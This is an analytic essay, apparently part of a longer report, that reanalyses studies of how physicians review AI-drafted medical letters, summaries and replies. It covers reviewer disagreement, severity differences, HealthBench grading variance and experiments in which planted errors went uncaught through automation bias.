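Letters with more errors, or more serious ones, tended to get lower recommendation scores. Pakull and colleagues counted a minor error as 1 point, a major one as 2 and a critical one as 3, and the total had a rank correlation of −0.54 with the recommendation score. Squaring that gives 0.29, so the errors that reviewers marked account for a little under a third of the variation in how the scores ranked. However, the same panel marked the errors and gave the scores, so a strict reviewer who marks many errors and gives low scores would strengthen the correlation even if the letters were all equally good.

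Dislike of machine-like style might explain some of the remaining variation. The letters modeled on a human example scored slightly lower, which suggests that style wasn't the main reason for low scores. But those letters also contained more factual errors, which may have hidden any benefit from the style.

### How far the reviewers agreed about errors

Pakull and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.94 for critical errors, which they call almost perfect agreement and take as support for their critical error rate. For errors of any kind, AC1 was 0.72. Because AC1 tends to be high when errors are rare, it helps to use the coefficients to estimate how many paragraphs the raters disagreed on.

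Both AC1 values fit the published totals (230 of 1,420 paragraphs with errors) only if each paragraph counts twice, once for each reviewer, which makes 710 different paragraphs. An AC1 of 0.72 then means that both reviewers flagged an error in about 43 paragraphs, while only one of them flagged another 145. Only one reviewer therefore saw an error in roughly three quarters of the flagged paragraphs. Cohen's kappa for the same ratings would be about 0.25.

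The figure for critical errors is even less informative. The two main groups of critical errors total 42 marks. If the two reviewers had never marked a critical error in the same paragraph, AC1 would still have been about 0.94. Some of the disagreement may have been about grading, with one reviewer calling an error critical and the other calling it major.

The number of letters with a critical error also depends on how one combines the two reviewers' counts. The researchers averaged them, and the median for the 25 letters written with the example was 0.5 critical errors, so at least 13 of those letters must have had a critical error marked by at least one reviewer. The reported 10 are presumably the letters whose average was at least 1. If so, in at least three others one oncologist saw a risk of harm to the patient and the other did not.

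### Facts copied from the prompt

The researchers supplied the examples to set the tone, but the model sometimes also copied facts from them. In one case, the board had recommended evaluating the patient for a clinical trial targeting the tumor's mutation. The letter left out the trial and instead recommended off-label use of olaparib, a cancer drug that appeared in the prompt's example but not in the board's protocol for this patient.

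Pakull and colleagues attribute 18 critical marks in six letters to such copying. Besides drugs, the model copied the names of clinical trials that were irrelevant to the patient's case. It also described guideline-recommended treatments as off-label because the treatment in the example was off-label. Two reviewers could mark the same mistake, so there may be fewer than 18 separate mistakes.

This is a systematic model error caused by the example in the prompt. The letters written without an example serve as a control, since the same model wrote them about the same cases. Confirming the error also takes very little judgment, because a lenient reviewer who searches for olaparib in the letter, the board's protocol and the example will find it in the same places as a strict one. Such a search could also catch copied content that both reviewers had missed.

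The larger group of critical errors, 24 marks in 12 letters, is harder to classify. It occurred with both prompts, though more often with the example. These were errors about what was clinically relevant. The model explained genetic changes that didn't affect treatment, left out secondary options such as genetic counseling, or misdescribed the strength of the evidence. These errors may be systematic too, but nobody has traced them to a cause. Clinicians can also reasonably disagree about how much a patient needs to hear about a genetic change that doesn't affect treatment.

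The rise from 5 to 10 letters with a critical error was not statistically significant, and with 25 cases it could hardly have been. The researchers used a sign test, which ignores ties, so only cases where one letter had a critical error and the other did not would count. Even in the most favorable arrangement, with five such cases all in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.06. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that the example did no harm.

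It also doesn't cast doubt on the copying, which is evident from the text of the letters. But it's uncertain how common the copying is. It appeared in six of the 25 letters (24%), but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 45%, and another model or another example might give a different rate.

Automatic scoring would have led to the opposite conclusion. With the example, the model's median word overlap with expert-written letters rose from 0.53 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the copying may have raised the overlap, since a passage taken from an expert's letter is likely to share words with other letters by the same expert.

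### Whether the reviewers had different thresholds

Pakull and colleagues offer two explanations for the spread in recommendation scores: the letters differed in quality, and clinicians may have different thresholds for recommending an AI draft. They add that separating the two would take a study in which more reviewers rate each letter.

Chance differences in which letters each reviewer received are unlikely to explain the whole spread. If all seven reviewers judged alike and each letter had a 46% chance of an unfavorable score, a given reviewer would score 12 or more of 14 letters unfavorably about 0.3% of the time. Two of the seven reached about that level, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such studies. A dozen or so ratings per reviewer are too few to detect differences as modest as those among the examiners McManus and colleagues studied, but the gap between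 2 and 12 unfavorable scores out of 14 is much larger.

An uneven assignment of letters could still have contributed. For example, the two unfavorable reviewers might have received more of the difficult cases or more of the letters with copied facts. But only six letters contained copied facts, so even if both reviewers had rated all six, those letters would account for at most 12 of their 24 unfavorable scores.

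A model like the one used for the physicians' exam could estimate each reviewer's severity from the published scores, without new ratings. Because two reviewers scored every letter, the model could adjust for which letters each reviewer received, as long as shared letters link all seven reviewers.

Even if some reviewers were clearly more severe, they might not have a higher standard for recommending drafts, because they might just be better at noticing faults. The number of errors each person marked would help distinguish these explanations. If the two unfavorable reviewers marked about as many errors as their colleagues on the same letters, they more likely had a higher standard. If they marked twice as many, they may have checked more carefully.

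Conversely, some of the generous reviewers may have missed errors. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest that automation bias might partly explain the low estimates of editing effort. But they did not test how well the reviewers checked, by planting errors, for example, so any errors that both reviewers missed went unrecorded. The training and the side-by-side display probably made checking easier than it is in a busy clinic.

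The panel also did not rate any human-written letters, although the hospital had some. Pretzell, Fleischhauer and colleagues had evaluated letters of this kind in *MyCODE*, and both lay readers and clinicians received them well. If the researchers had mixed a few into the set, they might have been able to tell a reviewer who disliked AI drafts in particular from one who would seldom recommend any letter.

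The paper's list of contributions suggests that the seven reviewers were coauthors. If so, people who worked in the same center, had the same training and knew the project still disagreed this much. It is hard to say whether outsiders would have given lower scores, but there is little reason to expect them to agree with each other more.

### Checking human-written and model-written summaries

Two other studies had clinicians review human and machine text side by side. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) took the hospital records of 100 patients and compared two summaries of each stay, one by the patient's clinician and one by a language model. They split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some of them whole sentences and others single claims, such as that the patient had a history of lung disease.

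Three clinicians from a group of 25 checked each statement against the patient's notes. They labeled it supported, not supported (including partly supported and contradicted statements) or not addressed. They saw the statements one at a time and did not know whether a person or a model had written them. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

| Source and form of the statements | Agreement, all statements | Agreement where at least one clinician chose "not supported" |
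|---|---|---|
| Model, single claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Model, whole sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Clinician, single claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Clinician, whole sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

The clinicians agreed more about the model's statements than about the human authors' statements. The model had written its summaries from the same notes that the reviewers later searched, so most of its statements had a match there. The human authors had also drawn on bedside conversations and notes from other wards, which the reviewers did not have. When a human statement had no clear match, a reviewer had to decide whether the notes failed to support it or did not address it. The higher agreement therefore does not show that the model wrote better or that its errors were easier to spot.

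The human summaries were also written more loosely. Nearly 20% of their sentences were fragments, vague remarks, instructions or questions rather than checkable claims. This is probably not the main reason for the gap, because single claims rarely had these problems and agreement on them still differed by 15 percentage points.

The gap in agreement disappears among statements that at least one clinician labeled as not supported, where agreement was about one-third whoever wrote the text. Agreement is lower here partly because this selection leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted. Still, agreement is one-third when two clinicians choose one label and the other chooses a different one, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The high overall agreement comes largely from statements that nobody questioned.

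A clinician who disagrees with the other two may be right, having found a contradictory note that they missed. Chung and colleagues settled such cases by majority vote and called in more clinicians only for the 478 statements on which all three had chosen different labels. A statement with a real error would therefore count as supported in the reference answers if two of the three reviewers overlooked the error.

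The statements and the clinicians' annotations are available to other researchers as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), unlike the Essen data. The researchers assigned 12 patients at random to each of the 25 clinicians. If the release identifies who gave which label, others could estimate how readily each clinician withholds the label "supported" and how much of the disagreement these differences explain.

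### Radiologists reviewing reports without knowing the author

In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model that describes the findings in chest X-rays. The study used 600 examinations from the Mayo Clinic, each with the radiologist's original report and one from the model. Nine radiologists were split into three groups, each with two senior radiologists and one resident, and everyone in a group reviewed the same reports. They did not know which reports came from the model, and the researchers told them not to correct style. Dislike of AI or of machine-like prose should therefore have had little influence on the results.

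The reviewers still disagreed a great deal. Each scored every report 1 if it contained a critical error, 2 if it contained only insignificant errors, and 3 if it was acceptable as it stood. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), averaged 0.44. The table shows how often reviewers in a group flagged the same problem.

| Author of the report | Sentences or omissions flagged | By one reviewer only | By two or three reviewers |
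|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 302 | 258 (85%) | 44 (15%) |
| Model | 369 | 295 (80%) | 74 (20%) |

Real agreement was even lower, because Sharma and colleagues counted two reviewers as agreeing if both changed the same sentence, even in different ways, or if both added something missing from the same report, even if they added different things. For example, one of the model's reports placed the tip of a catheter in the upper part of the large vein above the heart. One radiologist changed the location to a neighboring vein, another wrote that the catheter looped into a vein in the neck, and the third left the sentence alone. The first two counted as agreeing, although they gave different locations.

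Most flags in the human reports also came from a single reviewer, so reviewers can disagree this much even when a person wrote the text. The pattern was similar in the Essen letters, where about three quarters of the paragraphs with a marked error had a flag from only one of the two reviewers. The comparison is limited because the radiologists were interpreting images, which can be ambiguous in ways that a written protocol is not.

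Some of the disagreement was about how serious the errors were. Residents and senior radiologists accepted a similar share of reports without changes, but residents more often called an error critical, while seniors more often called it insignificant. A panel with more residents might therefore find a higher rate of critical errors in the same reports.

The three most senior radiologists later reviewed every case in which anyone had reported a critical error, and decided by majority. The share of reports with a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1% for the model and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original radiologists. The review could only remove errors from the count, because it excluded reports in which no one had reported a critical error. The gap between the model and the radiologists barely changed, from 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points, but the model's reports went from about one and a half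 times as likely as the radiologists' to contain a critical error to about two and a half times as likely.

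## How much of the disagreement comes from who the physician is

The Essen panel was too small to show how much reviewers usually differ in severity. HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, offers far more ratings. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running it. The test contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. Borgohain and Mariathas used physicians' judgments of such answers to estimate that differences between individual physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in those judgments. Even with that small share, a fairly strict physician in this group would reject about 1.7 times as many answers as a fairly lenient one.

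### 60,896 yes-or-no judgments

OpenAI collected the judgments to check whether a language model could grade answers the way physicians do. A physician read a conversation, a model's answer and a single criterion, and decided whether the answer met it. In an example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes is nervous about starting insulin, and one criterion is whether the answer addresses her fear of needles. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria like this, written for particular conversations. The judgments that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed used only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations and that physicians had largely agreed on.

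A case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. The 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels, about 330 each, across 29,511 cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, disagreements were nearly always one-to-one ties.

The labeling task is simpler than reviewing a draft at work, because the physicians did not know the patient, had no medical record to open, and did not have to edit or send anything. Their labels are therefore better evidence about severity than about how carefully clinicians check drafts in practice.

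Borgohain and Mariathas coded each label as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fitted a reduced version of the variance model used for exam marks, with terms only for the physician and the criterion.

| Source | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 6.6 percentage points |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 16.9 percentage points |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% | 38.4 percentage points |

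Standard deviations are easier to interpret than shares of variance. The model's average pass rate is 75.8%. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would pass about 69% of answers, and a physician one standard deviation more lenient would pass about 82%. A hospital's impression of the model would therefore be quite different depending on which of the two it relied on.

By this measure, the physicians differed about as much as examiners in the UK physicians' exam. Near a pass rate of 76%, 6.6 percentage points correspond to roughly 0.36 on the log-odds scale, and McManus and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.33 among those examiners. The comparison is approximate because the two models differ. Examiners accounted for 12% of the variance in the exam. Physicians account for a much smaller share here because a single yes-or-no label varies a great deal for other reasons,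 so the smaller share doesn't mean that they were more alike.

Physicians graded different cases, so some of the 6.6 points may reflect weaker answers rather than the physicians' severity. When Borgohain and Mariathas added conversation theme to the model, the physician's share fell from 2.4% to 1.8%.

### How much of the remainder is disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% remainder as noise, although it also includes real differences between cases. The dispute rate can be used to estimate roughly how much of the variance is disagreement, though the paper does not do this. If a share p of physicians would pass a case, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), and two physicians picked at random will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance within cases is therefore half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance within cases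 is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18.

| Part of the variance | Approximate size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 0.07 | 39% |
| Physicians' overall severity | 0.004 | 2% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | 0.106 | 59% |

If the criterion's share (0.029) comes entirely from differences between cases, about 0.042 is left for differences between answers. The published remainder of 0.148 includes this 0.042, so a little more than a quarter of what the paper calls noise is probably real variation in the answers.

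Severity then accounts for about 4% of the variance within cases, instead of 2.4% of the total variance. That corresponds to less than one of the 22 percentage points in the dispute rate. A check in the paper is consistent with this, since removing the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 points. The check is weak, because seven of 186 physicians could hardly have moved the average much, and it doesn't measure the spread among the other 179.

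Severity matters much more when one person reviews many drafts. Over 100 answers, the variance from other disagreement falls from 0.106 to about 0.001, while the variance from severity stays at 0.004. Severity would then account for about 80% of the difference between two reviewers' pass rates on the same answers. Knowing who the reviewer is therefore helps a good deal in predicting their monthly failure rate, though little in predicting whether a particular answer will pass.

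The 2.4% may also leave out part of a physician's influence. A physician might be strict about safety advice but lenient about tone. A single severity term averages these habits, so they could cancel out. Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applies each criterion. This term accounted for half of the share previously attributed to the criterion and left the remainder unchanged.

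This result is odd because two physicians who apply the same criterion differently disagree about the same cases, so a term for such differences should mostly reduce the remainder. An even split of the criterion's share would be expected if the old and new terms described the same variation and the software could not separate them. According to the paper, fully crossed effects would also have suited the data better but were too demanding to compute. Part of the 15.8% may therefore reflect physicians' differing interpretations of the criteria. If all of it did, physician identity would explain about 18% of the total variance and 30% of the variance within cases. The true figures are probably well below that, because some criteria are surely harder to meet than others.

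### Which cases physicians dispute

Physicians don't necessarily disagree most about the criteria that answers fail most often. The criterion being graded explained 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passed, but 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Across HealthBench's seven themes, the dispute rate ranged from 19.2% for hedging (how an answer expresses uncertainty) to 30.0% for context seeking (whether the model requests missing information).

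Physicians disagreed more about borderline answers than about clearly good ones. Where the average pass rate was above 94%, they disagreed in 1.9% of cases, and where it was below half, they disagreed in 38.5%. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the relationship as an inverted U, with agreement at both ends, although these two figures show agreement only at the good end. The pattern is partly circular, because the researchers measured quality with the same labels that define a dispute. If two physicians split over a case, its pass rate is 50% by definition. When the researchers excluded each case's own labels from the quality measure, quality still predicted disputes but explained only about 3% of the variation.

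The clearest predictor of disagreement was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. One tag marked uncertainty that more information could resolve, such as when the user left out an important detail or phrased the question ambiguously. Another marked questions that could not be settled with medical knowledge.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
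|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference group |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

This odds ratio means that the odds of a dispute were about two and a half times as high when information was missing as in the reference group. A plausible explanation is that physicians fill the gap with different assumptions. If nobody says whether the woman with the cough has had her blood test, one physician may assume she has and accept a reply that leaves it out, while another assumes she hasn't. In a clinic, both could check her record, so part of this disagreement should disappear, at least among reviewers who do.

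Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, which is more surprising. This is possibly because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can still agree that an answer should say so. The interval is compatible with a modest effect, since an odds ratio of 1.25 would mean a dispute rate of about 16%. The three groups' combined dispute rate is 19.2%, the same as the hedging theme's, so the comparison probably covers only that theme. Questions about which treatment to choose might give a different result.

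Borgohain and Mariathas regard the tags as a fairly clean causal test because the tagging was separate from the grading. But nobody removed information from conversations at random. Physicians may have judged the incomplete conversations against different criteria that were harder to apply, such as whether the model asked a suitable question. A second set of tags points the same way as the first. When physicians had judged the context insufficient, 35.3% of cases were in dispute, compared with 25.8% when they had judged it sufficient. But the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disputes.

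A physician's specialty had no detectable effect, but the test could easily have missed one. The physicians were anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred each one's specialty from the type of case that physician graded most often. On average, that type made up only 42% of a physician's cases. A dermatologist who mostly graded general questions would be counted as a family doctor. A language model had also assigned each question a specialty. Comparing the questions by specialty showed small differences overall, but no two specialties differed significantly.

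Disagreement was hard to predict from the text. A model using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Models using numerical representations of the full text scored slightly below 0.5. A hospital probably could not use simple text features to pick out the drafts that need a second reviewer.

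Some of the disputes may not reflect lasting differences between physicians, but the data cannot show how many because nobody judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that day-to-day variation might make up 20% to 40% of their remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, an ambiguous finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Such biopsies are among the hardest to classify, so the range is little more than a guess for ordinary health answers.

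### Yes-or-no criteria and overall ratings

In Essen, reviewer identity seemed to matter far more. From the published counts of unfavorable scores, the standard deviation between reviewers can be roughly estimated at 25 percentage points after allowing for chance, compared with 6.6 in HealthBench. Seven reviewers are too few for a precise figure, and the 186 HealthBench physicians give a better idea of what is typical. But even if the Essen estimate were double the true value, the oncologists there would still have differed about twice as much as the HealthBench physicians.

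The difference probably comes largely from the question the physicians answered. To give the recommendation score that Pakull and colleagues asked for, each reviewer had to decide how much a stiff sentence matters compared with a missing fact, how much risk is acceptable, and whether an AI draft is worth having at all. A physician who has to say whether a reply mentions emergency care makes few of these decisions, so tolerance for machine-written text can hardly affect the answer. Physicians had also already largely agreed on the 34 HealthBench criteria, which would reduce disagreement further.

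Borgohain and Mariathas suggest instead that the yes-or-no format may hide differences. They compare their 2.4% with a coefficient of 0.43, which they call "substantially higher", that Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported in *MedHELM* for clinicians using five-point scales. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from the physicians, which rises with disagreement, while the 0.43 is an intraclass correlation, which rises with agreement.

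The 0.43 also doesn't reflect how harshly each clinician rated. In that study, 20 clinicians rated 56 model outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and at least two clinicians rated each output. Before calculating agreement, Bedi and colleagues rescaled every clinician's scores to the same average and spread, which removed the difference between a clinician who mostly gave 2s and one who mostly gave 4s.

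A fairer comparison uses the agreement between HealthBench physicians. By the rough estimate above, 0.07 of the total variance of 0.18 lies between cases, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.39 for a single physician. The 0.43 applies to the average of two clinicians, and the equivalent for one is about 0.27. Part of the 0.39 comes from some of the yes-or-no criteria being easier to meet than others. Leaving out all of the variance due to the criterion lowers the figure to about 0.28, practically the same as 0.27. These two studies therefore give no good reason to think that either format produces more agreement.

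Metwally and McDuff (2025) describe a direct test at Google in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*. Researchers split rating-scale questions about answers on metabolic health, such as advice on diabetes, into a larger number of yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed significantly more on the yes-or-no version, measured by intraclass correlation. The full list took too long to complete, so a language model selected the questions relevant to each answer. This cut the time by more than half, making the task faster than the rating scales, and preserved the gain in agreement.

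The result supports the explanation for the contrast with Essen, but it does not show that the raters differed less in severity. A score based on many small questions averages out some of the raters' individual quirks. The yes-or-no scores may also have separated good answers from poor ones more clearly, which by itself raises an intraclass correlation. In another part of the study, when the researchers left key health data out of the model's prompt and scored the answers automatically, the yes-or-no scores consistently fell, but the rating-scale scores often did not.

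Physicians still disagree a good deal when the questions are narrow. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, each with its own criteria for judging answers. Two physicians independently reviewed every criterion, and both approved 93.6% without changes. In the same sitting, they judged whether a model's answer met each one. On the 911 criteria whose wording was the same for both, they agreed only 75.6% of the time (a kappa of 0.51). Approving a criterion is evidently easier than agreeing on whether an answer meets it. The disagreements did not cancel out over a whole answer, and the two physicians' total scores differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

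Some criteria look narrower than they are. One, which appears in eight of the 79 conversations, requires that the response contain no factually incorrect information. A physician has to check the entire answer to apply it, so the label depends on how thoroughly they check and which inaccuracies they consider too small to count. A reviewer thought this criterion was impossible to judge and proposed deleting it from one of the conversations, but the team kept it. Another original HealthBench criterion penalizes "heavily technical terms like" and ends there, mid-sentence.

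Yes-or-no criteria also shift some of the judgment from the grader to whoever writes the criteria. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 30 criteria for each case, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians from leading hospitals write their own answers to 285 cases. Other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. Some of the missing points may have been real omissions, but physicians free to choose what to include evidently chose differently from the people who wrote the list. A grader using the list applies those people's priorities, and a fault they didn't anticipate may not count at all.

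Physicians who write criteria can also disagree. In one HealthBench conversation, a woman with postpartum depression asks when to take her sertraline, an antidepressant, so that she feels less groggy. Hisada and colleagues found that under the criteria, which combined several physicians' lists, an answer would lose 10 points for suggesting a changed dosing schedule without advising her to consult her psychiatrist, but gain 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose. The same advice could therefore both gain and lose points. Even if two graders agreed that an answer met both criteria, their labels would not show that the physicians who wrote the criteria disagreed about what the woman should do.

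## Experiments with errors planted in the AI output

The HealthBench physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases they judged, and without an independent record of which answers were faulty, we can't tell from their votes who was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known mistake in a model's output and seeing whether the reviewer corrects it. This helps distinguish a reviewer who checks every line from one who checks nothing, since both may approve a sound draft unchanged, but only the first is likely to catch a dangerous mistake.

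Hospitals that use AI drafts generally count on clinicians to catch errors in them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review as effectively and consistently as this requires.

A planted error separates an inattentive reviewer from a tolerant one only if every clinician who noticed it would correct it. Suppose researchers had planted the wrong duration in the reply to the woman with the cough. Dr Ahmed never opened the record, and Dr Brandt saw the mistake and thought it harmless. Both would have sent the reply, and the researchers would have counted two identical misses. If they had instead planted a recommendation for a cough medicine to which her record lists a severe allergy, Dr Brandt would have removed it and Dr Ahmed would have missed it. For milder errors, researchers also have to ask reviewers what they noticed.

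### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe an experiment that they and their colleagues published in the journal npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited and then "sent" in a simulation. The physicians worked at 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error:

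- a typing mistake in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to convey how urgent a possible blood clot was
- a reply that treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug and did not mention diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to adequately address each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

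Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. That is seven to nine people per draft, so another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in or corrected it inadequately. Dr Costa similarly rewrote most of the cough reply but kept the wrong duration.

In signal detection terms, most of the physicians' misses look like failures to detect the error rather than a high threshold for correcting it. They may plausibly have noticed the typing mistake and let it pass. But if tolerance explained most of the misses, they should have fixed the dangerous errors much more often than the trivial one, and they did not. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the missing ketoacidosis, and no more than seven dealt with any of the other errors. An omission is harder to notice than a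 wrong word, which may account for the small difference. A physician who had realized that the child might have ketoacidosis is unlikely to have sent advice about a stomach virus.

Each physician's ability to detect errors would be hard to calculate, because a physician who rewrites a sentence in a correct draft may think the sentence is wrong or may simply prefer other words.

The experiment doesn't show whether the drafts caused the misses, because all 20 physicians worked from drafts. Without them, some physicians might still have overlooked ketoacidosis or given outdated vaccination advice from memory. To attribute the errors to automation bias, researchers would have to give a comparable group the same messages without drafts.

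Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations for the missed errors. A plausible diagnosis in the draft may make it harder to think of others, an effect they call functional fixedness. Physicians may be less critical of a draft that agrees with what they already expect. People also monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems, and most of the 18 drafts were fine. Overworked physicians may also welcome anything that saves time. Any of these could produce the same misses, and the experiment was not set up to distinguish them.

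The explanations matter for choosing a remedy. Biro and Ratwani propose that software could highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medicine names, so that physicians verify them. Highlighting might well have exposed the typing mistake, but it would not have helped the child with ketoacidosis, because the draft contained nothing about the condition to highlight.

### Trust in the drafts and the spread between physicians

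After the task, the physicians said what they thought of the drafts.

| Statement about the drafts | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% |
| Trustworthy | 90% |
| Reduced mental workload | 80% |
| Safe to use | 75% |
| Empathetic | 75% |
| Accurate | 70% |

Of the 20 physicians, 19 sent at least one reply containing an error, and 15 called the drafts safe. At least 14 therefore called the drafts safe just after sending a faulty reply.

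This isn't necessarily simple overtrust, because the statements were about the drafts in general, and 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. A physician could reasonably call such a set helpful, and even mostly accurate, without being able to say which four drafts were wrong. Lee and See call this poor resolution, and surveys of satisfaction with a drafting tool don't measure it.

The experiment gives good evidence that physicians as a group miss errors like these, but very little evidence about how much they differ. The one physician who caught all four errors may have been lucky rather than unusually careful. If each of the 20 physicians had a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, at least one would catch all four in about one experiment in five. Four errors per person are also too few to rank the others. A physician who catches a third of errors in the long run will catch at least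 two out of four about 40% of the time, and will then look above average.

Researchers can also identify errors without planting them if they know what was said in the consultation. In a second study that Biro and Ratwani describe, two physicians and two researchers playing patients read out 11 scripts of real consultations while two AI scribes took notes. The researchers then checked each of the 44 notes against the scripts. They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, most often omissions. The physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

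These were the scribes' own errors, so the study gives a better idea of how the software fails than planted errors can. But with only two physicians doing the editing, it can't show how reviewers vary.

### Wrong diagnoses after a course in AI

A randomized trial in Pakistan compared faulty output with sound output, although the physicians were diagnosing cases rather than editing replies. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to critically evaluate a model's output. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of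 the six cases.

About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
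| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the second group did as well as the control group on those three, its average on the faulty cases would have been about 62%. Its scores on the faulty cases would also have varied more, with a standard deviation of roughly 35 points compared with 20 in the control group. This wider spread could have arisen because some physicians followed the wrong advice completely and others ignored it. It could also have arisen because some planted errors were easier to spot than others, even if the physicians were all alike.

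Some of the 14-point difference comes from missing correct advice rather than from receiving wrong advice, because the control group had correct recommendations for every case and the other group lacked them for three. The effect of missing that help was probably small. In an experiment by Goh and colleagues, summarized by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The interval around the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. The physicians and cases were different, but on this evidence the wrong advice probably accounts for most of the 14 points.

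Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not test whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse.

A follow-up trial tests a change to the display instead. In the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, physicians evaluate six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and some of the recommendations are wrong. One group also receives a "nudge" consisting of the model's general accuracy and a color-coded signal of how confident physicians should be in each recommendation. The entry describes only the plan, so it is not evidence that the nudge works.

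A general accuracy figure can correct a physician's average level of trust, but it can't help them choose which recommendations to doubt. Only the signal for each case could do that, and only if it shows a warning color when the model is wrong. A systematic error could easily come with a reassuring color, because the model's confidence may be just as high each time it repeats the mistake.

### Two measures of calibrated trust

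*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured whether physicians trusted the model at the right moments, which a fall in average scores doesn't show. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis or treatment.

For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. The physician judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The researchers planted no errors and used the answer key to identify the ones CORA made.

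The 736 decisions allowed the researchers to calculate two measures from an existing framework:

relative AI reliance = switches to the model's correct answer ÷ all decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and the model was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ all decisions in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong

When the physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. With perfectly calibrated trust, both figures would be 100%. A physician who always copied the model would have 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse. These physicians distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, but they made the wrong choice about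 a third of the time in both situations.

The physicians' average accuracy still improved, from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answers to 82.6% afterwards. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who copied every answer would have scored higher while accepting all of its errors. When a model is more accurate than its reviewers, copying its answers raises their overall accuracy, so researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong to find out whether reviewers catch its errors.

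The results changed sharply with the physicians' opinion of the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
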